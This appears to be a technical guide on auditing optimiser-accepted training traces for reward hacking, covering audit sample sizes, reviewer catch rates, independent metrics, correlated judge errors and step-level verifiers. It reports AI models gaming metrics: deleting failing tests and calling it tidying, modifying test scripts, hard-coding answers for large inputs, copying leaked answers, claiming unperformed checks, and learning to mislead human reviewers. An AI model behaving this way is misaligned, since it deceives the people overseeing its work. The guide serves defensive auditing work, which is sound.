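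| Prompt | Pass visible tests | Pass hidden tests | Bad share of accepted traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting | 52.5% | 50% | 4.8% |
| Optimised | 68.5% | 55% | 19.7% |
| Cleaned | 57.3% | 55% | 3.9% |

Cleaning lowers the visible-test score by 11 points and leaves the hidden-test score unchanged, so the deleted lines only helped the model game the metric. If the hidden-test score had fallen as well, the auditor would probably have deleted something useful and should put it back. If the two scores had stayed 13.5 points apart, the hack would have to come from somewhere else, such as a leftover phrase, a worked example or the model's tendencies.

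The starting prompt isn't always a good baseline. Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Reflection in the Dark*, gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for grade-school maths, and the search lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. Comparing the prompts line by line can't reveal a fault they share, so it is worth scoring a plain, hand-written prompt alongside the other three.

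## Human spot audits

Retesting the cleaned prompt shows whether the scores hold up, but a person must still read the traces, because tests can't reveal every bad habit that fine-tuning would copy. Judging all 6,000 accepted functions from the code-writing program would take too long, so auditors read a sample.

### How many traces to read

If a share p of the accepted traces is bad, then n traces drawn at random are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad trace, that probability has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

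n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The size of the batch hardly affects how many traces need to be audited. When 1% of traces are bad, the formula gives a sample of 299 traces, and the exact figure for a batch of only 6,000 is 291.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every bad trace they read. If they catch only a share r of those bad traces, p becomes p × r, and the sample must be larger.

| Bad share of the batch | Reviewer catches all | Catches 70% | Catches 50% |
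| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 traces | 42 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 598 |

Suppose a reviewer reads 300 traces and finds nothing wrong. If p is the share of bad traces in the batch, solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/300, so the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the batch is bad. This is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n clean readings. In a batch of 6,000, that limit is 60 bad functions, or 86 if the reviewer catches only 70% of the bad ones. If the reviewer finds one bad trace, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3/n.

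A sample this small can estimate how many functions in the batch are bad, but checking it removes few of them. If 600 of the 6,000 functions are bad, a reviewer who reads 300 will find about 30 and leave about 570 in the batch.

### Rejecting a whole batch

Human spot audits can use acceptance sampling, which factories have long used to decide whether to accept a delivery. Before anyone reads a trace, the developer sets the sample size and how many bad traces it must contain for the whole batch to be rejected. Setting that threshold first makes it harder to explain away bad traces later.

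The strictest plan is to read 59 traces and reject the batch if any is bad. A batch with 5% bad traces then passes only 5% of the time, but a batch with 1% bad traces fails 45% of the time. Reading 181 traces and rejecting the batch at the fifth bad one takes three times as much reading, but the 1% batch then fails only 4% of the time, and the 5% batch still passes only 5% of the time.

Under the strict plan, a reviewer who wrongly flags one sound trace in 20 would reject a perfect batch 95% of the time. A second reviewer or a set of hidden tests should therefore confirm each flag before it counts.

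The developer also should not keep drawing new samples from a rejected batch until one passes. A batch with 5% bad traces has a better than one in five chance of passing the 59-trace plan at least once in five tries. The developer should instead fix the prompt or the metric and collect new traces, or check every trace in the part of the batch where the bad ones turned up.

### Reading more where the risk is higher

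With a uniform random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on easy tasks, which supply most of the accepted traces but fewer of the bad ones than hard tasks do. Suppose 5,000 accepted traces come from easy tasks and 4% are bad, while 1,000 come from hard tasks and 40% are bad. A uniform random sample of 300 would include only about 50 from hard tasks.

The auditor could instead stratify the sample, which means dividing the batch into groups and sampling each one separately. With 150 readings from each group, reviewers who catch everything would find about 6 bad functions among the easy tasks and 60 among the hard ones. That is 22% of the sample, but it would be a mistake to report 22% for the batch, because the sample contains far too many hard tasks. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to the group's size:

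(5,000 × 0.04 + 1,000 × 0.40) / 6,000 = 10%.

The standard error of this estimate is 1.5 points, compared with 1.7 for an even sample. The gain is larger for the hard tasks alone, where the standard error falls from 6.9 points to 4.0. This added precision helps the developer decide whether to drop the hard tasks.

An auditor can divide the batch by pass rate under the starting prompt. The number of attempts is another way to divide it, as Rao and colleagues' expert re-marking showed. If the metric returns fractions, the auditor can also divide by score. Traces just above the threshold may be half-finished work, and gamed traces may well have full marks, so people need to read traces from both ends of the score range.

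Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a close published example in *Hippo*, a paper on a memory system they built for AI agents. They collected 7,937 traces that had been accepted by the automatic evaluator of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. A model judge flagged 412 of them as successes for the wrong reasons. In one, the agent took a single action and returned an empty answer, which the evaluator matched to a reference answer of "N/A". Two people then read 200 traces, 20 flagged and 20 unflagged from each of five websites.

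Excluding six traces that had no clear, agreed label, 89 of the remaining 194 (46%) were bad. However, flagged traces made up half of the sample and only 5% of the full set. Weighting Song and colleagues' counts by website and by the judge's label gives about 555 bad traces in the full set, or 7%.

Weighting changes the judge's catch rate even more. The judge flagged 86 of the 89 bad traces in the sample, or 97%, but its weighted catch rate is only about two-thirds, because each bad trace it missed represents many others that nobody read. This estimate is rough because it depends on just three missed traces, and one more from the GitLab site would have added 100 to the weighted total. Measuring a catch rate well requires the tedious work of reading many traces that the check has cleared.

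### How often reviewers miss bad traces

The 70% in the sample-size table is close to a figure measured in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether training a model for human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, rate highly.

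For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This served as the stand-in because a pilot study had shown that reviewers mostly relied on a few easy tests of their own. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests.

The students approved 29.6% of the wrong programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after it, so their catch rate fell from about 70% to 52%. At the lower rate, an auditor looking for a problem in 1% of traces would need 574 readings, compared with 299 if detection were perfect. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the later wrong programs often passed all three to five of a student's tests, while the earlier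 ones had typically failed the first. The later code was also more tangled, which pushed the students towards testing it instead of reading it.

Wen and colleagues found larger effects when reviewers had up to three minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories. In two versions of the experiment, reviewers' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70%.

The question-answering results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never saw the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and was rewarded for sounding right. When they repaired both faults and switched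 to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They repeated only one of the two question-answering set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human reviewers.

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that many developers cut long inputs. They had withheld the stories on purpose to imitate reviewers without time to check long sources. Withholding them may be realistic for some companies, but it makes the result much narrower than the original paper suggests.

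The programming result is more credible. Training also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, and they didn't rerun that experiment. The programming result also matters more here, because passing two easy tests is much like the code-writing program's metric. Wen and colleagues changed the model's weights, and a prompt search may have a weaker effect on how convincing the wrong programs look. Still, a reviewer who tries a few easy inputs repeats a check that the bad functions have already passed.

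Experts also miss failures, or at least disagree about what counts as success. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, re-examined 30 web-agent traces that another dataset's expert annotators had labelled successful, and judged eight to be failures. They used different guidelines, which may explain some of the eight disagreements.

### Whether reviewers agree

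Few studies know the right answer for every trace, so most report how often two reviewers agree. Raw agreement is misleading when bad traces are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 5% of traces at random will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two reviewers agreed on 93% of traces, κ would be only 0.26.

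Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the question. Song and colleagues' two annotators agreed on whether a success was genuine in 97.5% of traces (κ = 0.95). In Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian's *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three engineers reached 0.78 on whether a coding trace contained a hack. But in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), annotators reached only 0.29 on whether an agent had really verified its work. An agent can write that it has checked something when it hasn't, and the transcript may not show whether it did.

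Reviewers find it harder still to say where a long trace went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked computer science students to find the step that caused the failure in traces averaging 156 steps. Pairs of students chose the same step 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. An auditor of accepted traces wouldn't know, as these students did, that the task had failed. It is therefore safer to ask reviewers whether to keep a whole trace than to train on what remains after they cut out the bad part.

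Two auditors who agree can still both be wrong, because the same trick can fool them both. If they often disagree, then at least one of them is often wrong, or the instructions are too vague to apply.

### What the reading costs

Judging a trace properly takes longer than the minute needed to skim a short function. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) read traces of several agents working together on industrial tasks. Reviewers in *Counsel* (2026) checked errors that a model had already marked in traces from two agent benchmarks, τ-bench and the code-based DA-Code. Annotators for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) had the most work, checking about 286 claims and 155 actions per trace.

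| Kind of trace | Time per trace | 59 traces | 299 traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short programs (Wen and colleagues) | about 9 minutes | 9 hours | 45 hours |
| Industrial workflows (*Beyond Final Answers*) | 8–12 minutes | 8–12 hours | 40–60 hours |
| τ-bench (*Counsel*) | 20 minutes | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| DA-Code (*Counsel*) | 30 minutes | 30 hours | 150 hours |
| Web research (*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*) | 75–150 minutes | 74–148 hours | 374–748 hours |

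One person would need at least a week to rule out a problem affecting 1% of the code-writing program's traces, even if they caught every affected trace they read. For research agents it would take months, and most developers will have to settle for ruling out problems that affect 5% or 10% of traces.

### What reviewers should see

A transcript contains the model's account of its own work and its tools' output. To review code, a reviewer also needs hidden test results, a list of file changes and a reference solution. The file changes matter because a model can delete a failing test and describe this as tidying up. Hidden tests resolve most questions about whether the code works, so the reviewer can concentrate on how the model arrived at it.

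A reference solution saves time but may itself be wrong. Rao and colleagues show a maths problem that asks for two values, but its reference solution gives only one. A good function may also look nothing like the reference, so a mismatch is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that the function is wrong.

Clear criteria probably help as well. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators used a list of pass-or-fail requirements and screenshots to judge whether agents had completed long computer tasks. They agreed on 89% to 99% of traces, depending on the agent, with κ between 0.77 and 0.88. Their question was easier than whether an agent had really checked its work, so the list and screenshots may explain only part of the difference.

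A reviewer who already knows that every hidden test passed may only skim the reasoning, so it is better to record a first verdict from the transcript, the file changes and the reference, then reveal the test results and record a second. Comparing the first verdicts with the test results also gives an estimate of the reviewer's catch rate on this batch, at least for functions that don't work.

### Keeping the review blind

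Reviewers shouldn't know which prompt produced a trace, how it scored or how many attempts it took, since any of these could sway them. *Trace2World* (2026) used anonymous packets for this reason when two annotators, with a third to settle disputes, checked an automated reviewer of simulated apps. For one of the methods that built the apps, the humans failed seven of the 33 cases that the automated reviewer had passed, or about a fifth. An auditor who compared only the average pass rates (16.7% for the automated reviewer and 19.4% for the humans) would have missed this, because the rates look close.

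Showing reviewers a model's verdict makes long traces manageable, but reviewers tend to focus on the passages the model flagged and may miss errors that it missed. *SearchAuditor* (2026) considered unaided reading too slow for its failed traces, which averaged 65,100 tokens. It had Claude Opus 4.6 propose likely errors, which one annotator per trace then confirmed, corrected or discarded.

Rosset and colleagues measured how an automated verifier's verdict affects human reviewers' judgements. Annotators judged 106 web-agent traces without help, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their judgements on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. In those cases the verifier had usually identified a specific failure they had missed, so many of the changes were probably improvements. Some could also be deference, and the experiment can't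 separate the two.

The difference matters when auditors then use the same labels to grade the verifier. The verifier's agreement with the annotators was κ = 0.39 on their blind judgements and 0.63 on their informed ones, while the annotators' blind agreement with each other was 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but on task success this holds only for the informed labels. An auditor who wants both the help and a fair measurement should collect the blind verdict first and keep it. Another option is to give annotators help but hide only the label under test, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *HACKTRACE* for a model-assisted audit of 305 coding traces.

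### When to use two readers

To find a rare problem, it is better for a second reader to read new traces than to reread the first reader's. If each reader independently catches 70% of bad traces, two together catch 91%, and the auditor needs 328 traces to find a problem that affects 1% of them. That takes 656 readings, compared with 427 if one person reads each trace.

The second reading is more useful for estimating how much the first one missed. Suppose two people independently read the same 300 functions. One finds 24 bad ones and the other finds 21, with 14 in common, and hidden tests confirm that all of them are bad. The first reader caught 14 of the second reader's 21, which suggests the first reader's catch rate is 67%. Dividing 24 by that rate gives about 36 bad functions in the sample, five more than the 31 the two readers found between them.

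This calculation assumes that a function that fools one reader is no more likely to fool the other. Convincing hacks tend to fool both, so the true number is probably higher than 36. The auditor can check by slipping in some known bad functions and counting how many the readers catch. Ten would be too few, because a reader who catches seven of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

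Having two people mark part of the sample is usually enough. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* did this for 30% of its traces from three agents, with a third annotator to settle disagreements. *Counsel* had three people mark the first 15 traces and one person mark each of the rest. Starting with a shared set exposes vague instructions early, but 15 traces may contain only one or two bad ones, too few to reliably estimate how many the reviewers will miss.

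## Second metrics and panels of judges

An auditor who reads only a sample leaves most of the bad functions in the batch, but an automatic check can score all 6,000. These functions have already passed the selection metric, so the auditor needs an independent one.

### Choosing a second metric

For code, the second metric is usually a set of hidden tests, which run each function on inputs that neither the program nor the optimiser has seen. For tasks with a known solution, the auditor can check results against a reference answer. For open-ended work, the auditor can use a model judge, as long as it differs from any judge used in the selection metric. The auditor can also look at user outcomes, such as whether programmers kept a function or rewrote it. These come closest to what the developer wants, but they arrive late, exist only for programs already in use, and depend on users noticing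 faults.

Changing the model behind a second judge may not make it different enough from the first. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a model judge to check each answer against a list of criteria for that question, called a rubric. Three frontier judges from different companies then applied the same rubric. When the training judge was strong, its scores stayed close to theirs. But judges who saw no rubric preferred the answers the model had given before training, and rated the later ones lower for factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, which favours long answers. A better judge with the same rubric would miss the same problems, so the auditor should write a new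 rubric or ask for an overall comparison.

An audit can afford a better judge than a search can, because it scores each trace only once. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models against GPT-4o-mini and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much. At the prices they list, scoring 6,000 traces once with Sonnet would cost about $100, assuming 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per trace.

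The second metric should score the saved outputs. Running DSPy's evaluation tool again with the new metric would rerun the program, which could produce different outputs.

### Measuring the gap

The score gap is the rise in the selection metric minus the rise in the independent one:

gap = (S_after − S_before) − (I_after − I_before).

In the earlier example, the optimised prompt raised the code-writing program's visible-test score by 16 points, from 52.5% to 68.5%, and its hidden-test score by 5 points, from 50% to 55%. The gap between the two gains is 11 points.

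Subtracting the starting scores removes any constant difference in strictness. If one judge is always ten points harsher, its starting and final scores are both ten points lower, so the change between them is the same. Yang and colleagues rely on the change for this reason. In their medical run, the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. A fixed bias can't make one score fall while the other rises, although the stronger judge's errors could have changed as the answers did. The run used reinforcement learning over hundreds of steps, so a prompt search may well produce a smaller gap.

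*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to prompt search, because its coding agents had fixed weights and an outer search loop steered by visible test scores. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might join tables and group rows in separate queries, and a hidden test would do both in one query. A reference solution passes both sets, so here even the plain difference between the two scores is informative.

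Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests under all three search methods. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Codex's gap was largest under the method that always kept the best-scoring program so far.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is also what we would expect if they were worse at making features work together. Editing the prompt can remove a hack, but it can't close any part of the gap that comes from a lack of skill.

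A small drop in score on held-out data is normal. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports that most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. The median drop was much larger for runs that a judge had labelled as hacked, but the judge had seen the held-out scores, so the larger drop doesn't independently confirm the labels.

A single trace has no earlier score to compare against, so its gap is the difference between its two scores. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, label an output as a hack whenever a flawed reward scores it higher than the true reward does. Their flawed coding reward favoured solutions that passed some but not all of ten tests. Models trained on the true reward still met this definition 11% to 15% of the time, although they were never rewarded for it. Most of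 those outputs were presumably ordinary mistakes. A gap on one trace is therefore good evidence that the trace is bad, but weak evidence that the model was gaming the reward.

For rubric-based metrics, Yang and colleagues measure the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects. Eight such criteria out of 20 give a share of 40%, about the average late in their medical run. An auditor can sort traces by this share and read the highest first.

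### What hidden tests miss

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents hard programming problems, hid a random 30% of each problem's tests (ten at most), and had people review the suspicious solutions. On the 145 problems with sound tests, 70 of Claude Code's solutions passed all the visible tests. Seven of those were hacks or heuristics, such as solving small inputs by brute force and returning a fixed answer for large ones. The hidden tests caught four of the seven, but also flagged two honest solutions that each failed one test.

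The three that escaped detection were heuristics. The hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones, and that pool had too few cases on which the heuristics failed. Splitting an existing test suite at random therefore gives weak protection. It is better to have someone who hasn't seen the visible tests write new ones from the specification, with combined features, large inputs and edge cases.

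Hidden tests also can't catch a shortcut that produces correct output. In one run, Gemini modified the testing script, but its solution was correct anyway. A program that copies a correct function from a leaked answer file would pass any test of the function, and training on its trace would teach the model to look for answer files. Catching that would require checking how the program reached its answer.

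### Combining several scores

An auditor with several judges needs a rule for turning their scores into one decision. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement. A majority vote is the other common rule. Suppose three judges score traces out of 10, the pass mark is 6, and λ is 0.5.

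| Trace | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Majority | Mean minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, but one judge dislikes it | 9, 8, 4 | 7.0, keep | 4, drop | keep | 4.7, drop |
| Bad, fools one judge | 10, 5, 4 | 6.3, keep | 4, drop | drop | 2.9, drop |
| Bad, fools two judges | 9, 9, 3 | 7.0, keep | 3, drop | keep | 3.0, drop |
| Bad, fools all three | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0, keep | 8, keep | keep | 8.0, keep |

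The mean score lets a flawed trace through if one judge overrates it enough, and a majority vote does if most judges are wrong. The minimum score is stricter because every judge has to overrate the trace, but it can also reject sound traces, as can the penalised mean.

The same trade-off appears with pass-or-fail checks. Suppose three independent checks each miss 30% of bad traces and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If the developer deletes every trace that any check flags, only 2.7% of the bad traces survive, but the developer also loses 14.3% of the sound ones. If the developer deletes only traces with at least two flags, 21.6% of the bad traces survive and only 0.7% of the sound ones are lost. Deleting on a single flag is usually worth the loss when sound traces are plentiful, but it may delete too many of the scarce sound traces from hard tasks.

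All four rules keep the last trace in the table. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates a bad trace by three points, it gets the same scores as a trace that really is three points better. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a hidden test or a careful human reading.

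Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules for picking the best of 32 answers to grade-school maths problems. A panel of five judges picked slightly better answers than its members did alone, but no rule clearly beat the plain mean. Only 3% of the model's answers were right, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Reward-model ensembles

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested most of these rules on reward models, which learn from preferences to score a language model's outputs. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and trained much smaller ones on its preferences. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five of the smaller models, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

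In one experiment, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. This is the part of the study closest to filtering traces, because the language model's weights don't change. As the number of answers grew, the gold score never fell with the minimum or the penalised mean, but it fell with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

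Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. Summaries that the separately pretrained ensembles chose as the best of several candidates beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

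Some hacks survived even in the more diverse ensembles. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these features, so averaging their scores didn't help. A larger evaluator trained on the same preference data showed less hacking than a separate model not trained on that data. An auditor who builds the second metric from the selection metric's data risks underestimating hacking in the same way.

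Later designs mostly reduce the computation that ensembles need. Some give one network several scoring heads, and others average the weights of several reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges a mixture of specialised networks into a single reward model. These designs still don't eliminate reward hacking, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes ensembles as only reducing it.

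### The arithmetic of shared errors

If two checks each miss a share m of bad traces, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that escapes both is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.3, this is 9% when the misses are independent and 25.8% when they correlate at 0.8. For the 600 bad functions in the running example, the formula gives these numbers:

| Correlation | Escape both checks | Bad functions left |
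| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.0% | 54 |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 79 |
| 0.56 | 20.8% | 125 |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 155 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 180 |

One check alone leaves 180. Adding an independent check catches 126 of those, but adding one with a correlation of 0.8 catches only 25.

For a panel of n judges whose errors have average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges can't exceed 1/ρ, however many the auditor adds. This number measures how much averaging across judges reduces the variance of their error rate, so it doesn't tell the auditor how accurate a majority vote will be.

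### How often judges make the same mistakes

Measured correlations between judges' errors are well above zero. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel barely matched its best member on one dataset and did worse on two others. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people disagree about many of these pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. However, a test on choosing the better of two responses gave almost the same result, equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

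More accurate judges make more of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The rate was higher for pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

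Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among newer judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that accuracy, when one is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time.

The errors of frontier judges and small open models were barely correlated (0.07), and adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. A weak judge is therefore more useful for choosing which traces a person should read than for deciding which to delete.

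A low correlation between judges' votes can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on some response pairs so that the errors fell where position-biased judges already favoured the wrong response. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. Yet on pairs where at least 75% of judges agreed, 21% of the decisions were wrong. A filter that discounted the biased judges gained 2.3 points. On eight natural fact-checking datasets, neither of their specialised filters beat a plain majority vote.

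These studies used sentence pairs, exam questions and short responses, so their correlations may not hold for long traces. The auditor can measure the overlap by running both checks on traces that people have labelled and counting the bad ones that both miss. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting rule. Here too, the auditor should add known bad traces, since a random sample of 100 traces from the running example would contain only about ten bad ones.

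### Judges that favour similar models

Judges also tend to prefer outputs that resemble their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores judges gave other models and those models' similarity to the judge. Strong models resemble each other, which explains some of the correlation, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

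The size of the bias varies by model. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges scored their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. To separate favouritism from real quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) makes a similar comparison for medical answers, using a panel of outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

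The second judge in an audit should therefore come from a different model family than the model that wrote the traces, and preferably a different family than the selection judge too. Removing model names from the traces isn't enough. Models from different companies can also be similar, so the auditor should still check how often the second judge catches known bad traces from the same program.

### Keeping the second metric independent

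A second metric stays independent only while nobody uses it to choose prompts. Suppose a developer audits a prompt with hidden tests, rejects it, and reruns GEPA until a prompt passes. If each gamed prompt has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%. The optimiser had no access to the hidden tests, but the developer used them to select a prompt, which favours prompts whose faults the tests miss.

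Adding the second metric to GEPA's score has the same effect much faster. Afrin and Shihab show that the upper bound on how much the best of K candidates can be overrated grows with √(ln K), so going from 16 to 256 candidates raises it by 41%. The bound applies to a search that learns from earlier scores only if the judges' errors remain equally well behaved given everything the search has learned. Once the search has found what the judges overrate, this condition fails.

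A developer who wants to use hidden tests during the search should write two sets. The first can guide decisions about prompts, which makes it part of the selection process. The second stays locked until the developer has chosen the prompt and collected the traces. If the batch fails that final check and the developer changes the prompt in response, the next audit needs new tests. Logging each use of the locked set helps, because a pass on the first attempt is much stronger evidence than a pass on the tenth.

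## Checking reasoning steps and execution records

Hidden tests and second judges score what a trace produced, so they miss a program that copies a correct function from a leaked file. Catching that requires a process verifier, which checks how the program reached its answer. The verifier checks written reasoning step by step and, for an agent that runs commands, checks what happened on the machine.

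### A right answer from a wrong argument

Most research on checking written reasoning uses maths. Rao and colleagues show a model's solution to a problem about complex numbers. In it, a is a real number, z is a real multiple of i (the square root of −1), and (2 + i)z = 1 + ai³. The question asks for |a + z|, the size of a + z. Shortened, the solution runs as follows:

1. Write z = bi, where b is real.
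2. Since i³ = −i, the equation becomes (2 + i)bi = 1 − ai.
3. Expand the left side to get −b + 2bi = 1 − ai.
4. Match the real and imaginary parts to get −b = 1 and 2b = a.
5. So b = −1 and a = 2.
6. Therefore z = −i, and |a + z| = |2 − i| = √5.

The answer is right, but step 4 should give 2b = −a, not 2b = a. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, since 2b = a would make a equal to −2. The second error cancels the first, though the answer would have been right even without the second, because |−2 − i| is also √5. A metric that compares final answers can't detect either error.

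*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* lists several ways a flawed solution can still reach the right answer, including losing a sign that disappears in an absolute value and rounding too early when the final answer is itself rounded. A wrong method can also give the right answer by coincidence. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that uses the formula for a circle's circumference to find its area, which works when the radius is 2 because both formulas give 4π.

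### How a process reward model scores a trace

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, usually from 0 to 1. To score step 4, for example, it takes the question and steps 1 to 4 as input.

People can produce the training labels by marking each step as right or wrong. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that this is expensive, so many developers use automatic labels. One automatic method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This measures the chance of success from that step, not whether the step is valid. Step 4 above could get a high label because continuations reach √5 whether a comes out as 2 or −2.

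The auditor then has to turn the step scores into one score for the trace. Suppose a process reward model gives the six steps above 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and gives every step of a sound 40-step solution 0.95. (These scores are invented.)

| Rule | Flawed six-step trace | Sound 40-step trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Geometric mean | 0.73 | 0.95 |
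| Average | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The product of the step scores ranks the sound trace below the flawed one because the sound trace is longer. The geometric mean corrects for length but, like the average, dilutes the bad step's low score. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) makes the general point that the same step scores can rank solutions differently under different rules for combining them, so an auditor should treat the rule as part of the check.

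The right rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores mean. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) uses the last step's score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which looks for the first error. The lowest score fits an audit best because the aim is to find any bad step. It still penalises length a little, since a longer trace gives the model more chances to underrate a sound step. No rule helps with a step that the solution left out, because it has no score.

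### Critique models and proof checkers

A critique model is a language model that writes out what is wrong with a solution instead of returning only a score, so an auditor can check the criticism. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, prompts a model to identify the earliest flawed step even when the final answer is right.

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a stricter verifier, which checks every step for every type of error and accepts a solution only if all the checks pass. This can reject many sound solutions. With six steps and five error types there are 30 checks, and if each independently flags a false error 1% of the time, the verifier rejects 26% of sound solutions.

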